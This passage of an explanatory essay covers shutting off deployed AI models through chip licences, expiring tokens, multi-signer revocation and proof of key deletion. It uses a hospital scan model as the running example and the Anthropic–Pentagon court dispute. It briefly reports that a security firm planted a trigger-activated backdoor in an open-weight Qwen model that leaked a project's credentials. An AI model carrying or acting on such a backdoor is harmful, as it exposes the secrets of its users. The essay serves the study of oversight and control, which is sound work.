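A lost issuer key is worse, because it can turn an outage into a permanent shutdown. In Petrie's later design the public key is part of the chip's wiring, so if an attacker destroyed every copy of the matching private key, no new licence would ever work. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each backup could also be stolen, so he would use different keys for different batches of chips to limit how many one stolen key could unlock.

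Ordinary maintenance can also cause a refusal. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* explains that changing a driver, the operating system kernel or the inference server changes the attestation measurements, and that somebody must record and approve the new ones before the production keys are available again. If the hospital installs an urgent security update on a Saturday night and the developer's approver is away until Monday, the hospital can't use the model until then.

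The sensible remedy for the hospital is a reserve. The developer could issue each machine an emergency token worth 200 scans and require an explanation whenever a hospital uses it. Across the 1,000 machines, this would raise the maximum number of scans possible after revocation by 200,000. That seems acceptable for a chest-scan model, but it might not be for a model that could help somebody build a weapon.

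### Who should be able to stop a model

The argument for a fast shut-off is that a danger may emerge only after many people have the chips or the model. Petrie gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can design bioweapons. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that laboratories could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, and argue that the means of enforcing a pause must exist before anyone needs them.

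The proposal concerns large training runs, but a regulator that paused training by withholding chip licences could also stop a hospital's scans. To avoid this, the regulator would have to know which chips belong to hospitals. Petrie suggests that licence applications could state each chip's owner, purpose and location, which would help if applicants told the truth.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows why customers may object to a single company having this power. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, after the company refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In April, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had told a federal appeals court it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed and could not see how the Pentagon used them.

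The courts reached different results under different laws. In August a judge in California ruled the designation illegal and found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). In September the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority was concerned about restrictions built into Claude that had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

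An expiring token would have given Anthropic the off switch it told the court it did not have, because Anthropic could have stopped a model by not renewing its token. A government that considers built-in refusals a security risk would object more strongly to a supplier with that power, and a hospital could reasonably object too.

A foreign regulator would face the same distrust. Several signers can share the power, but the number of signatures required has two opposite effects. If any *k* of *n* signers can renew a token, a thief needs *k* keys to forge one, while *n* − *k* + 1 signers can stop everybody by refusing. With five signers:

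| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that stop renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule as one possibility. With nine regulators, six would have to sign, so any four could halt the chips.

A group could instead issue long-lived tokens and require several signatures to cancel one. No single signer could then switch off a hospital's model, but a customer could block the cancellation. For chest scans, that weakness is probably worth accepting. Rivest suggested promising that a certificate is definitely good until one date and probably good until a later one, and the developer could make the same promise about tokens. The hospital could then rely on the model until the first date whatever happened, and the developer could demand fresh permission after that.

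Revocation sometimes depends on a party other than the issuer. Around 2012, Google decided to distribute its own list of revoked certificates to Chrome through software updates. Topalovic and colleagues objected that this made Google a single point of failure, and that software and hardware makers may have less reason than the certificate authority to act. Several phone makers had still not blocked certificates from DigiNotar, an authority that attackers had broken into the year before. Similarly, a developer that wants to cancel a token inside a chip may depend on the chip's manufacturer to deliver the update.

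### Delegated tokens and derived models

If the developer cancels the hospital's token, any narrower token the hospital made from it should stop working too. Macaroons make this easy because every narrowed copy contains the original identifier, so the developer only has to list that identifier as revoked once. To cut off the radiology department alone, the hospital can add a caveat in advance that requires frequent approval from its own server, then stop giving that approval.

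In Kuri's system, each issuer can withdraw only its own statements. If the developer withdraws its endorsement of the hospital, a clinic that got its rights through the hospital loses them, unless another trusted issuer has also endorsed the clinic. An issuer can also "burn" its identity by signing a message that cancels everything it has signed. This is useful if someone steals the issuer's key, but the thief can sign the same message and cut off every customer at once.

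Which derived models a revocation should cover depends on the reason for it. If the hospital stops paying, the key broker should refuse keys for the hospital's own copies and descendants of the model. If the developer finds that the base model misses a certain kind of tumour, the refusal should cover its descendants at every customer until somebody has tested them, since fine-tuning may not have fixed the fault. If the hospital's own fine-tuning caused the fault, the broker needs to refuse keys only for that model and its descendants, which it can find using lineage records.

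None of these controls work on unencrypted copies derived from a model. Help Net Security describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When triggered, the model disclosed a project's credentials. Alibaba could publish the hash of such a copy as a warning, but this would protect only people who checked it, and only against that exact file.

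### Evidence that a key is gone

When the hospital's contract ends, the developer may ask for proof that the hospital's server has erased the decryption key. A log entry reading "key wiped" is weak evidence because a program's change of state does not prove that its memory is clear, as the Agentic AI Foundation's article on the Weight Custody Manifest warns.

Attestation is better evidence of deletion if the approved software can respond to a lapsed authorisation only by overwriting the key and the weights and then signing a fresh nonce. Shutting down a confidential virtual machine also provides some evidence, because the processor discards the key that encrypted the machine's memory. Both kinds of evidence depend on the hardware being sound.

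Researchers working on small devices have developed a stricter test. The developer sends enough random data to fill all of the device's storage, followed by a nonce, and asks for a hash of the two together. A device that secretly kept a 32-byte key would have no room for 32 bytes of the random data, and could not compute the right hash without guessing them. The test doesn't work if the device has hidden storage or can use another computer, so it is hard to apply to a hospital server with a network connection and removable disks.

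Even a perfect test would cover only the device being examined. Anyone who had already extracted a 32-byte key could have written it on a sheet of paper as 64 hexadecimal characters.
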